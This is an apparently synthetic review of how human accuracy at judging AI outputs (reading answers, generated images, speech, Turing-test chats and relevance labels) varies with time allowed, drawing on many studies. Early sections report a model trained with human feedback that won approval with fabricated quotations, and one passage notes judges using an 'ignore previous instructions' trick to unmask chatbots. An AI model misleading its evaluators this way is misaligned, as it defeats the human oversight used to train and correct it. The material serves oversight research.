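# How human accuracy at judging AI outputs changes with the time allowed

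## What a time–accuracy curve shows and how it is measured

People judge AI outputs to train and test AI systems and to catch their errors, and they have limited time for each judgment. A time–accuracy curve plots the share of correct judgments against the time allowed for each one. A developer who knew the curve for a task could work out whether allowing ten more minutes per answer would catch more mistakes or only raise the cost of reviewing.

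Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a long passage, a question about it with two possible answers, and a language model's argument for one of them. One question concerned the redirection of funds and open-access journals: would it improve the publications, or bring publishers more money? The model chose the money, which was wrong, and backed its choice with quotations full of dollar figures that Wen and colleagues class as fabricated. The person judging the answer approved it, citing the statistics. (The model was a version of Llama 2 7B, small and weak by current standards.)

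Wen and colleagues allowed judges three minutes, with passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), or roughly 3,700 words. *Howzat?* (2024), a study of hints for novice programmers, cites an average reading speed of 238 words per minute for non-fiction. At that speed, a judge could read about 120 words in 30 seconds, enough for the question and the start of the model's argument. In five minutes, the judge could read a third of the passage or search it for the quoted sentences. In an hour, the judge could read the whole passage, look up every quotation and still have time to make the case for the other answer.

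Mistakes like this one matter when developers use the verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgments of a model's outputs, train a second model to imitate those judgments, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. If judges approve wrong answers that look well supported, training rewards such answers. Wen and colleagues note that this feedback often comes from untrained, anonymous users who spend about a minute on it.

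*Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark that gives AI agents freelance projects, asked evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes deciding whether a project succeeded. That was workable in October 2025 because the agents' work often had glaring errors, but the paper predicts that checking will take longer as the work improves. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts already needed over an hour on average for each comparison. The length of an output is also a poor guide to how long it takes to judge. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that a brief response can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess.

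### Terms

The judge is the person who decides whether an output is correct, better than another, or made by an AI. Ground truth is the answer that experimenters treat as correct when they score the judge. It usually comes from people who had more time than the judge. For the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer.

The chance level is the accuracy of random guessing. Wen and colleagues cut the reading questions from four options to two, which raised the chance level from 25% to 50%. The ceiling is the accuracy a given judge approaches on a task as the time allowed increases. A good judge can have a low ceiling if experts disagree. Human graders in *GDPval* agreed with one another 71% of the time, so if one expert's verdict served as ground truth, an equally good expert would score about 71%, however much time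 they had.

The marginal gain is the extra accuracy from one more unit of judging time. A false acceptance occurs when a judge rates a wrong or flawed output as good, as in the open-access case. Deference means accepting the AI's answer without an independent reason to think it is right.

The time limit, set by the experimenter or employer, is the longest a judge may spend on one item, and it can differ from the time the judge actually takes. The two were nearly equal in the study by Wen and colleagues, where judges used the full three minutes on reading questions and about nine of the ten minutes allowed for checking a program. In *Confirmation bias*, by contrast, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked judges to research each AI answer for about 20 minutes and told a later group that it could take longer, though few of its members did. In *Howzat?*, the judges chose between hints so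 fast that they probably did not read most of them in full. When judges leave time unused, a curve of accuracy against the time limit flattens at the point where they stop working, whether or not more work would have helped.

### An illustrative curve

A simple formula for accuracy that climbs quickly and then levels off is

$$A(t) = c + (L - c)\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

Here $A(t)$ is accuracy when the judge has time $t$, $c$ is the chance level, $L$ is the ceiling, and $\tau$ (tau) is the time scale. After a time $\tau$, accuracy has risen about 63% of the way from chance to the ceiling, and each further $\tau$ closes about 63% of the remaining gap.

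Psychologists have long fitted this shape to choices that take a second or less. In a review of their methods, *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, Heitz (2014) calls it an "exponential approach to a limit". In *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions*, Baek and Park (2023) write it for two-option tasks as $0.5 + \lambda(1 - e^{-\gamma(x - \delta)})$ and credit Wickelgren. Their $\lambda$ corresponds to $L - c$ and their $\gamma$ to $1/\tau$. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* gives the same curve for d′, a measure of how well people tell two kinds of item apart, instead of percentage correct.

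Suppose a judge chooses between two answers, so $c = 0.50$, with a ceiling of $L = 0.85$ and a time scale of $\tau = 2$ minutes. These numbers are made up.

| Time allowed | Accuracy | Gain from one more minute |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 58% | 10.7 points |
| 1 minute | 64% | 8.4 points |
| 2 minutes | 72% | 5.1 points |
| 4 minutes | 80% | 1.9 points |
| 5 minutes | 82% | 1.1 points |
| 8 minutes | 84% | 0.3 points |
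| 1 hour | 85% | 0.0 points |

Going from 30 seconds to five minutes adds about 24 points. The other 55 minutes of the hour add fewer than three.

The $\delta$ in Baek and Park's version is a dead time during which the judge can only guess. It matters a good deal for AI outputs because the judge has to read them first. If the judge in the table needs a minute to read the two answers, the whole curve moves a minute to the right, so accuracy is 50% at one minute, 64% at two and 72% at three. An experiment with limits of 20, 40 and 60 seconds would then show no effect of time. An experiment comparing 10 minutes with 20 would show almost no effect, since the gap is under half a point. Yet the judge still has 35 points to gain at one minute and almost none at 10. A finding that extra time did not help is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far accuracy was from chance and from the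 ceiling.

The formula is only an illustration. One experiment that Heitz describes set deadlines of 200 to 700 milliseconds for naming a letter, which is very different from checking a program. Someone researching a point of contract law may learn nothing useful for 15 minutes and then find the sentence that settles it. That judge's curve would be a step, and only an average over many judges and questions would look smooth. The ceiling also depends on the judge's tools, such as web search. In the formula, accuracy can only rise with time, but real judges can become less accurate as they do more research. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, judges grew more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, after looking things up online.

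### Right outputs and wrong outputs

A single accuracy figure can also mislead about what a judge is good for. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are right. Then

$$A = p \times (\text{accuracy on right outputs}) + (1 - p) \times (\text{accuracy on wrong outputs})$$

*Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* explains that the overall accuracy of a medical test is likewise an average of its sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), weighted by how many ill and healthy people the study included. The same test's accuracy therefore changes with the mix of patients.

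A judge who always defers to the AI scores exactly $p$, the share of outputs that are right, and catches no errors. In the 20-minute research study by Recchia and colleagues, the AI was right 75% of the time, and the two main groups of judges averaged 73% and 74%. They would have scored higher by agreeing with the AI every time and doing no research. Recchia and colleagues therefore use deference as the baseline that any method of checking has to beat, and they report results separately for right and wrong AI answers.

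Two judges can have the same overall accuracy but catch very different shares of the errors. In an invented example with $p = 0.75$, a trusting judge accepts 95% of right outputs and rejects 10% of wrong ones, while a sceptical judge accepts 80% of right outputs and rejects 55% of wrong ones. Both have an overall accuracy of about 74%, but the sceptical judge catches more than five times as many errors. If ten more minutes per item turned trusting judges into sceptical ones, the overall accuracy curve would therefore be flat even though the judges caught far more errors. Overall accuracy becomes more misleading as models improve. At $p = 0.95$, the trusting judge scores 91% and the sceptical judge 79%, so anyone who selected judges on overall accuracy would choose the trusting judge, who still misses 90% of errors.

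Experiments with real people show the same two opposing effects. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, people answered reasoning questions with an AI assistant whose accuracy the experimenters controlled. Compared with having no assistant, accuracy rose 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell 15 points when it was wrong. If those effects held for any mix of answers, the assistant would raise overall accuracy whenever it was right more than about 38% of the time, and the overall figure would not show the harm from its wrong answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no meaningful change in overall accuracy when people saw explanations alongside an AI's predictions, but they relied on the AI more, often when its predictions were wrong. The most aggressively persuasive explanations also made people much slower without making them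 more accurate.

### Three ways to measure the curve

The cleanest design assigns time limits at random. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, asked visitors to a public website to tell photographs from AI-made images. From the sixth image on, the site randomly limited viewing to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds or set no limit. Random assignment spreads hard images and careful visitors evenly across the limits, so a difference in accuracy between limits is an effect of the limit itself. It does not show the effect of the time taken, since a visitor with 20 seconds may decide after three. To control the time taken, psychologists sometimes use a response signal, a tone at which the person must answer, neither sooner nor later.

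Measuring a curve with random time limits takes many hours once each judgment takes minutes. Heitz says that describing a curve requires at least three limits and that five to eight are not uncommon; Baek and Park describe six to eight limits with 100 trials at each as conventional. With six limits that double from one minute to 32, 100 trials at each would take a judge 105 hours if they used all the time allowed. Kamali and colleagues avoided this problem by using very short judgments and 50,444 participants, but few people have tried random limits with hour-long reviews.

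A cheaper design asks the same judge at several moments. Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers estimate how likely each of two answers was to be correct before they saw the AI's answer, after they had read it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. Comparing each judge's own estimates removes the effect of skill differences between judges and shows who changed their mind and in which direction. However, more than time changes between estimates. The second differs from the first because the judge has read the AI's answer, and the third reflects web search as well as 20 more minutes. Stating a view early may also make a judge slower to abandon it.

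The easiest design to run lets judges work at their own pace and records the time taken. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, collected 233 sessions of 20 images each from 165 users, who took 7.3 seconds per image on average. Accuracy was close to chance for fast answers and higher for slower ones. Records like these can show how long judges spend and whether slower answers tend to be more accurate, but not what would happen if the same judges had more time, because the time taken depends on both the judge and the difficulty of the item.

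Measuring accuracy by deadline and by response time can give opposite results, as an experiment without AI shows. In *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure*, Farashahi, Ting and colleagues (2018) asked people to decide which of two colours dominated a patch of dots, with deadlines set at random between 0.7 and 4.2 seconds. Accuracy rose from about 62% under the shortest deadline to a plateau near 78% under the longer ones. But within most deadlines, people's slower answers were less accurate than their faster ones.

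## Telling AI-made images, speech and conversation from human ones

The most complete time–accuracy curve for AI outputs covers only the first 20 seconds. It comes from the website experiment with random viewing limits that Kamali and colleagues ran between February and August 2024, which collected 749,828 answers. The curve uses the experiment's main phase, in which visitors judged 149 photographs of people and 450 images of people made with the image generators Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Visitors saw the time limit before each timed image, and the countdown began when they clicked to reveal the image.

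### Images seen for one to 20 seconds

Visitors with more time identified more of the AI images, though each additional second helped less. Each gain in this table is the change from the row above.

| Viewing time | Accuracy on AI images | Gain per extra second | Gain per doubling of time | AI images no better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | | | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 1.3 points | 2.2 points | 30% |
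| 10 seconds | 80% | 0.6 points | 3 points | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 0.2 points | 2 points | 17% |
| No limit | 82% | | | 17% |

The accuracy gained per extra second fell by a factor of about six as the time allowed increased. Each doubling of the time added a steadier two to three points, so accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of time up to 20 seconds. The accuracies are rounded, and the confidence intervals suggest that the last doubling added closer to 1.6 points. Visitors with no time limit scored 82%, the same as at 20 seconds, so more time brought no further gain.

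The last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most visitors with no time limit may have stopped looking within 20 seconds, as Pavão's users typically did. People who kept looking for two minutes might still find more.

On the photographs, accuracy also rose from 72% at one second to 77% at five, but then it levelled off. This is probably because an AI image can contain proof that it is fake, such as a hand with six fingers, while hardly any detail can prove that a camera took a picture. Someone who searches a real photograph for another 15 seconds therefore still finds no proof. The plateau also shows that visitors with more time got better at telling the two apart, rather than just more suspicious. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have called more of the photographs fake, and accuracy on the photographs would have dropped.

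Kamali and colleagues describe the images in the table's last column in two ways. In their results, they say visitors identified these images at a rate below chance, but in their discussion they say visitors mistook them for real at rates consistent with guessing. The second description is probably right. If visitors had been right less than half the time on 43% of the images, they would have needed to average about 89% on the rest to reach 72% overall, which is unlikely because the analysis leaves out every image that people identified more than 90% of the time. On either reading, the share of highly convincing fakes fell by more than half between one second and 20 seconds.

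Accuracy on some AI-made images rose by far more than the average of 10 points when people had longer to look. Kamali and colleagues show three that most visitors judged real after one second and most judged fake after 20 seconds. Accuracy on them rose from 38% to 65%, from 44% to 82% and from 27% to 70%.

The kind of flaw also made a difference. The researchers labelled the flaws in 218 of the images that visitors identified correctly less than 80% of the time. Some had anatomical flaws, such as an impossible hand or a neck that was too long. Others had stylistic flaws, such as waxy skin or film-poster lighting. Many had functional flaws, meaning objects that could not work or made no sense, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merged into a jacket.

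| Flaw in the image | Accuracy at 1 second | Accuracy at 5 seconds | Improvement from 1 second to no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | 59% | 63% | 11% |
| Stylistic | 60% | 63% | 11% |
| Functional | 55% | 60% | 18% |

Functional flaws are often away from the main subject, and viewers can spot them only if they know what the object should look like. When visitors explained why they thought an image was AI-made, 61% of the comments mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned functional flaws, yet the researchers found functional flaws in more of the images (59%, against 51% for anatomical ones). The comments suggest that visitors noticed functional flaws last, if at all. People seem to check faces and hands first and need the extra seconds for everything else.

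These results come from a deliberately difficult set of images. The researchers picked their 450 AI images from more than 3,000, leaving out those that looked fake at first glance. They then dropped every image that visitors identified more than 90% of the time, which removed 68 AI images and four photographs. When they later generated new images from the same prompts and used them without selecting among them, 84% were easier to spot than the originals. Accuracy on an ordinary batch of 2024 images would therefore have started higher and had less room to rise with viewing time. Generators better than these 2024 models would lower accuracy again.

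Visitors also learned the right answer after every image, so practice probably raised their scores. It should have raised them about equally at every viewing time, because the site drew a new time limit for each image. Accuracy varied widely between visitors. Of those who judged at least 10 images, 34% got nine or more of the first 10 right. Random guessing would produce a score that high about 1% of the time.

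### Less than a second

The exponential formula from the previous section closely fits the four accuracy figures for timed viewing of AI images, with a ceiling of 82% and a time scale of 5.6 seconds. But the fitted curve gives 70% accuracy at time zero, when viewers have seen nothing and should score 50%. Most of the rise from 50% to 82% must therefore happen within the first second, through a process much faster than searching for flaws.

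In *Detect AI-generated faces in a glance?*, a conference abstract, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed 112 faces to 38 people for periods between 17 milliseconds, about one refresh of an ordinary screen, and one second. Even at 17 milliseconds, people were right more than 83% of the time about real faces and about faces from Stable Diffusion. Accuracy was only about 20% on face swaps, in which software puts one person's face on another's head, and about 7% on faces from StyleGAN, an older generator. Scores that far below chance mean that viewers usually took these fakes for real rather than guessing.

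Longer viewing raised accuracy on the face swaps but lowered it on the StyleGAN faces. Accuracy could fall with time if a fake has no flaw that people can see, because a longer look then gives a careful judge more evidence that the face is normal and makes them surer of the wrong answer. Nobody in the experiment saw a face for more than one second, so it is unknown whether 10 or 20 seconds would have reversed the decline.

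*HYPE* (2019), a benchmark for image generators by Zhou and colleagues, measures the shortest exposure at which a judge can still tell a generator's images from photographs. Each block of 150 images, half of them generated, starts with an exposure of 500 milliseconds. Correct answers shorten the exposure, and *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021) explains that mistakes lengthen it. The exposure that comes up most often in a block is the judge's threshold, and the score is the average over three blocks. A higher score means a better generator, because people need longer to recognize its images as generated. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), a review, gives 250 milliseconds as an example of a threshold.

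Right after each image, the judge sees four other images for 30 milliseconds each. Psychologists use such images, called masks, to stop people from examining the original picture in memory after it disappears. Kamali and colleagues limited only how long the image stayed on screen, so their visitors could presumably keep thinking about a one-second glimpse for as long as they liked. This extra time may partly explain why they reached 72% accuracy after seeing an image for one second.

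The procedure in *HYPE* works only if judges answer better when they look longer. With the StyleGAN faces that Zhao and colleagues used, each mistake would have given the judge a longer exposure, which would have led to more mistakes, until the exposure reached its maximum without settling at a threshold. A second version of the benchmark avoids this problem by dropping the time limit and counting errors. According to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, it is also cheaper to run.

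### Longer clips and longer threads

Experimenters can vary how long people see a picture without changing the evidence it contains. The effect of time is harder to isolate with speech, because a longer clip gives the listener more evidence as well as more time.

In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 people listened to recorded dialogues, nearly all between 20 and 60 seconds long, and judged whether the second speaker was a person or a machine. The machines were nine systems that hold spoken conversations, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Listeners correctly identified these systems about 84% of the time and people 70% of the time. They were right only 64% of the time on a third set, which the researchers made by running natural-sounding scripts through text-to-speech software.

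Longer clips did not clearly improve accuracy. On the nine conversational systems, accuracy was 77% for clips of 25 to 30 seconds, 85% for clips of 40 to 45 seconds and 79% for clips of 55 to 60 seconds. Li and colleagues found no statistically significant trend in any of the three sets.

An effect as small as the one on images would have been easy to miss, though. Going from 20 seconds to 60 is about one and a half doublings, which would add three to five points at two to three points per doubling, and some of the groups at either end of the range contained only 30 to 50 judgments. In all three weak trends, listeners answered "human" slightly more often for longer clips, which made them right more often about people and wrong more often about both sorts of machine speech. That may well be noise. If the pattern is real, longer listening led people to mistake machine speech for human speech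 more often but barely changed their overall accuracy.

*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) varied the length of written conversations. Participants saw two Reddit threads side by side, one real and one generated by Llama 3 70B or GPT-4o, and judged which was human. The 203 who passed the attention checks were right 61% of the time. Length had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.36, meaning that chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong 36% of the time), although the researchers had predicted that longer threads would be easier. Accuracy peaked at eight comments, the only length at which people did significantly better than with a single comment, and was close to chance at 16.

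Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that readers of the longest threads may have tired, or that longer threads vary naturally enough to hide their origin. Tiredness seems quite likely. Participants did not have to spend 16 times as long on a 16-comment thread as on a one-comment thread, and if they spent about the same time on every pair, they must have skimmed the long ones. The result is therefore about the amount of text, and more time to read the same threads could still have helped.

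### Conversations of five and 15 minutes

In the standard Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then picks the one that seems human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 such games, each with a five-minute limit that covered both conversations. Half the games had eight messages or fewer. The judges were students at the University of California San Diego and workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The strongest AI systems were told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with this persona over the real person 73% of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B with the same persona 56%. They picked ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, 23% of the time.

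Five minutes gives judges little time to question two strangers, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute games that judges could not end early. The typical conversation grew to 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and Llama 56%. Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure does not explain their original findings.

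Participants picked Llama as the human 56% of the time in both the five-minute and 15-minute tests, but the two tests drew on different mixes of people. The five-minute figure combines students, who picked Llama 45% of the time, with Prolific workers, who picked it 65% of the time. Everyone in the 15-minute test came from Prolific. Among Prolific workers alone, the rate was 65% in the five-minute test and 56% in the 15-minute test.

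| AI system | Judges correct, 5-minute limit | Judges correct, 15 minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 35.3% | 44.4% | +9.1 points |
| ELIZA | 72.6% | 83.2% | +10.6 points |
| GPT-4.5, then GPT-5, with persona | 24.5% | 40.7% | different models |

Tripling the time may have raised accuracy by about 10 points, or it may have had no effect. Sampling error alone is consistent with anything from a two-point loss to a 20-point gain on Llama. The 15-minute judges were also new recruits, and each gave about half as many verdicts as the five-minute judges. That could matter, because accuracy in the five-minute Prolific group depended on how many games a judge had already played. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, note that judges got worse as they went on.

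Even if the gain is real, judges did not learn to recognise Llama. At five minutes, Prolific workers were right 35% of the time, well below chance, so the persona was misleading them. At 15 minutes they were right 44% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from guessing, so the extra 10 minutes at most weakened a false impression.

Within the five-minute test, Jones and Bergen also found no significant overall relationship between the length of a game and the judge's accuracy (p = 0.17). Judges did better in longer games against Llama and worse in longer games against ELIZA. The ELIZA result is probably because judges who quickly recognized ELIZA could end the game early, so the longer games were mostly played by judges who hadn't. In the 15-minute test, where every game ran to the end, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

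Accuracy depended more on who the judges were than on how long they had. With the same five-minute limit, students were right about Llama 55% of the time and Prolific workers 35% of the time. That gap of about 20 points is twice the change from allowing 10 more minutes. The students were questioning fellow students, so they could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. They also asked more logic and maths questions. But they did better than the Prolific workers with almost every type of question, so their choice of questions cannot fully explain the gap.

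### A test with no time limit

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) removed the time limit and got nearly the opposite result. Judges recruited at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. Games took about 14 minutes on average, and only four ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why models passed in other researchers' tests. They also note that models passed by a narrower margin at 15 minutes than at five, and ask what would happen with still more time.

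The researchers tested whether longer games produced more correct verdicts and found no significant effect (p = 0.17). This doesn't settle whether more time helps, because the judges made only one mistake against the computer, which left almost no variation in accuracy for duration to explain. Nearly all the mistakes came from a companion game, also described by Turing, in which the judge chats with a man and a woman and the man pretends to be the woman. Judges had no time limit in that game and took 24 minutes on average, but they were right 43% of the time, no better than guessing.

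Accuracy shows no consistent trend with duration across different Turing tests. Temtsin and colleagues describe an online game with two-minute chats in which players identified chatbots 60% of the time, and a small experiment in which judges with seven minutes identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games. Judges correctly identified Llama 44% of the time in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute test, and GPT-4-Turbo 97% of the time in the unlimited test, which lasted 14 minutes on average. These last two results differ by more than 50 points even though the tests took about the same time, so time cannot explain most of the difference. The small sample in the unlimited test cannot explain most of it either, because the 95% confidence interval for 36 correct identifications out of 37 is 88% to 100%.

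The model and its instructions probably explain most of the difference. Jones and Bergen chose their persona after trying five prompts on seven models. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time with the persona and 36% without it. Jones and Bergen also tested GPT-4o, a relative of GPT-4-Turbo, but only without the persona, and students with a five-minute limit correctly identified it as the AI 83% of the time. Unlimited time, the laboratory setting and everything else would then account for the remaining gap of about 14 points to the 97% for GPT-4-Turbo. Temtsin and colleagues did tell GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a Canterbury student, but they also told it to use formal language and make frequent grammatical errors, which is not how students usually chat.

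The speed of the replies could also have revealed which contestant was the machine. Jones and Bergen's software delayed each AI message by a time that depended on the message's length. Temtsin and colleagues used the prompt to ask the model to delay its replies, which a language model cannot do. Unless their software also added a delay, an attentive judge could have noticed that one of the two contestants replied faster than a person could type.

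Judges' skill at questioning is another possible explanation, and it affects how much extra time can help. In the five-minute games, 61% of judges' conversations included small talk, and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen found that judges were most often right when they typed something bizarre or told the other side to ignore its previous instructions, a common trick for making a chatbot drop its role. Few judges tried either. These tricks may work, or good judges may be the ones who think of them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, probably because models are trained on so much human writing about both. A judge who spends 10 more minutes on such questions gets more of the kind of answer the model imitates best. Judges who knew a lot about language models were not reliably more accurate.

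Attention and motivation may matter too. The Canterbury judges came to a laboratory, rehearsed with a practice chatbot and played a single game, whereas Prolific workers played several games online. Rahimov and colleagues deliberately varied the conditions, comparing a two-minute chat with a five-minute test on the same very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. When the model was instructed to act human, people identified it 44% of the time in the short version and 71% in the long one. Without those instructions, accuracy rose from 68% to 93%.

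Rahimov and colleagues partly credit the longer test for this improvement, but the experiment cannot show how much came from the three extra minutes. Each condition had 29 to 41 people, and the two versions differed in several other ways. The longer version also let people compare the AI with a real person side by side, paid a bonus for correct answers and used a quiz to screen out inattentive participants. The short version had no human partners, so anyone who always answered "AI" would have scored 100%.

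## Timed experiments on reading, relevance and fact-checking

People wrote nearly all the material in these experiments: science-fiction stories, newspaper articles, politicians' claims and a file of documents about a polluted town. The results are therefore indirect evidence about AI outputs. Judges read and search at about the same speed whoever wrote the text, so findings about how long a task takes should carry over to AI outputs fairly well. Error rates may not carry over, because a model trained on human approval can produce wrong answers that look better supported than most people's wrong answers do.

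### One or two minutes with a long passage

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether short arguments helped people answer questions about a text they had too little time to read. The 194 judges were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each question had one right and one wrong answer and was about a passage of about 5,000 words, usually a science-fiction story. Judges could study the question and both answers for as long as they liked. They then had 90 seconds with the passage and another 30 seconds to decide after it disappeared.

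The researchers made the choice hard by keeping wrong answers that had tempted earlier readers. Judges alternated between three versions of the task. With the passage alone, they were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Accuracy rose to 72–74% when judges also saw quotations that experienced writers had selected to support each answer. Adding a written argument for each answer did not raise accuracy further (68–71% or 72%, depending on how the wrong answer was picked).

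In an earlier pilot, a separate group of 55 judges worked under limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Parrish and colleagues raised the limit from 60 seconds because several judges said they could not finish reading the arguments, but the extra time made almost no difference to accuracy. According to the main text, judges were slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90, but according to an appendix, longer limits brought a small gain, mostly when judges had only the passage. No round of the pilot used both 60 and 120 seconds, so comparing those two limits also means comparing less practised judges with more practised ones.

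In the main experiment, judges who spent longer on average were no more accurate, though slower and faster judges may also have differed in skill. Stronger evidence is that most judges stopped before the time limit, so a longer limit could not have helped them. Judges took a median of 69 seconds with the passage alone and 54 seconds with quotations.

### Readers who had the whole text

The passages came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection built to test how well language models understand long texts. Each question has four possible answers. Pang and colleagues recruited 45 judges and invited all of them to answer both timed and untimed questions. In the timed version, a judge read the question, saw the passage for 40 seconds and then had five more seconds to answer. In the untimed version, a judge read the whole passage and answered 20 questions about it, which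 took 50 to 60 minutes.

Timed judges were right 48% of the time and untimed judges 91%. To compare these figures with the two-option experiment, suppose that a judge either knows the answer or guesses at random. If $A$ is accuracy and $c$ is the chance level, the share of answers the judge knows is

$$k = \frac{A - c}{1 - c}$$

| Time with the passage | Options | Accuracy | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|
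| 45 seconds | 4 | 48% | 31% |
| 90 seconds | 2 | 65–69% | 30–38% |
| No limit | 4 | 91% | 88% |

The middle row is an estimate for judges who had only the passage. The comparison is rough because that experiment had different judges, who faced the more tempting wrong answers. Still, judges with twice the time seem to have known about the same share of the answers, roughly a third.

Part of the gap between timed and untimed judges comes from how Pang and colleagues collected their questions. They paid writers a bonus for questions that most timed judges got wrong and untimed judges got right, and they dropped questions on which untimed judges could not agree. The untimed judges' votes also helped to set the correct answers. To estimate untimed accuracy more fairly, the researchers gave 367 questions to new untimed readers whose votes did not affect the correct answers. The majority of three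 readers was right 93.5% of the time, and 89% of the time on the questions that most timed judges had missed. An ordinary set of questions would probably show a smaller gap, but it clearly helped a great deal to read the text.

Accuracy can stay flat between one and two minutes and still rise this much later because judges can find an answer in two ways. They can search for a name or phrase, which takes well under a minute. On test questions written to be answerable this way, judges were right 84% of the time within 45 seconds. If the search fails, they have to read, and 5,000 words take about 21 minutes at an average reading speed.

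An extra minute then improves accuracy very little. In that minute, a judge reads about 240 words, or 5% of the passage. If one sentence settles the question and is equally likely to be anywhere in the passage, the judge has a 5% chance of reaching it in the extra minute. A guess between two answers would have been right half the time anyway, so accuracy rises by at most 2.5 percentage points, which could easily go undetected in a pilot with 55 judges.

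Many questions need more than one sentence, which delays the gain further. If a question depends on $n$ sentences scattered at random, a judge who has read a fraction $f$ of the passage has seen all of them with probability $f^n$. With three sentences, the probability is 0.1% after two minutes and 12.5% halfway through the passage, and it rises from 42% to 100% over the last quarter. In 26% of their ratings, untimed judges put the context needed at a third of the passage or more, which suggests that the harder questions are often of this kind.

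Nobody measured accuracy between two minutes and a full reading, so how it changes in that range is an inference. But a developer who tested limits of one and two minutes on a text like this could wrongly conclude that time does not matter.

Reading also takes less time per question when a judge answers more questions about the same passage. Wen and colleagues set a limit of three minutes per question, which is too short to read a new passage each time. At the same rate, a judge who answers 20 questions about one passage has an hour in total, which is enough to read all of it.

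Timed accuracy in QuALITY also rose with practice, from 40% in the first round to 58% in the last, though the time limit stayed at 45 seconds. Pang and colleagues think judges found better ways to search. Some of the rise may have come from removing inaccurate judges along the way.

### Deciding whether a document is relevant

Search engine developers need people to judge whether documents, often tens of thousands of them, are relevant to a topic, so they want faster judging. Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, asked 48 people to judge 120 newspaper articles each, with time limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Half the articles were relevant, and judges saw either the full text or a paragraph-long excerpt selected by software. The ground truth came from assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology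 (NIST).

| Time limit | Time taken | Accuracy | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9 seconds | 70% | 68% | 30% |
| 30 seconds | 12 seconds | 70% | 64% | 26% |
| 60 seconds | 17 seconds | 72% | 64% | 23% |

Judges given four times the time limit took only about twice as long. Their overall accuracy rose by two points, which was not statistically significant, but they wrongly accepted fewer irrelevant articles, a highly significant change. Most of this improvement did not show up in overall accuracy because they also accepted slightly fewer relevant articles.

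If only one article in ten were relevant and the acceptance rates stayed the same, accuracy would rise from 70% at the shortest time limit to 76% at the longest. In a labelling project where nearly all AI outputs were good, judges like these would be slightly less accurate with more time.

Judges accepted articles at a lower rate when they had longer, but Rahbariasl interprets the results as judges becoming more willing to accept them. The mistake seems to come from the thesis's formula for willingness to accept, which omits the minus sign found in the standard version. Its results therefore have the opposite sign from the one the thesis's interpretation requires.

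Disagreement about relevance probably also limited how accurate participants could be. Rahbariasl notes that NIST's judgments are inconsistent, and cites a check on an older collection in which two groups of assessors agreed less than half the time. *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), a published version with 60 participants, also found that a 15-second limit sped up judging without a significant loss of quality. Participants had the best experience with summaries and a 60-second limit.

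Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* that limiting time improves judgments, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds. Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments behind this conclusion. Workers in the United States and India rated documents on a four-level scale, and the researchers pooled several workers' ratings of each document. They measured agreement with expert ratings using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

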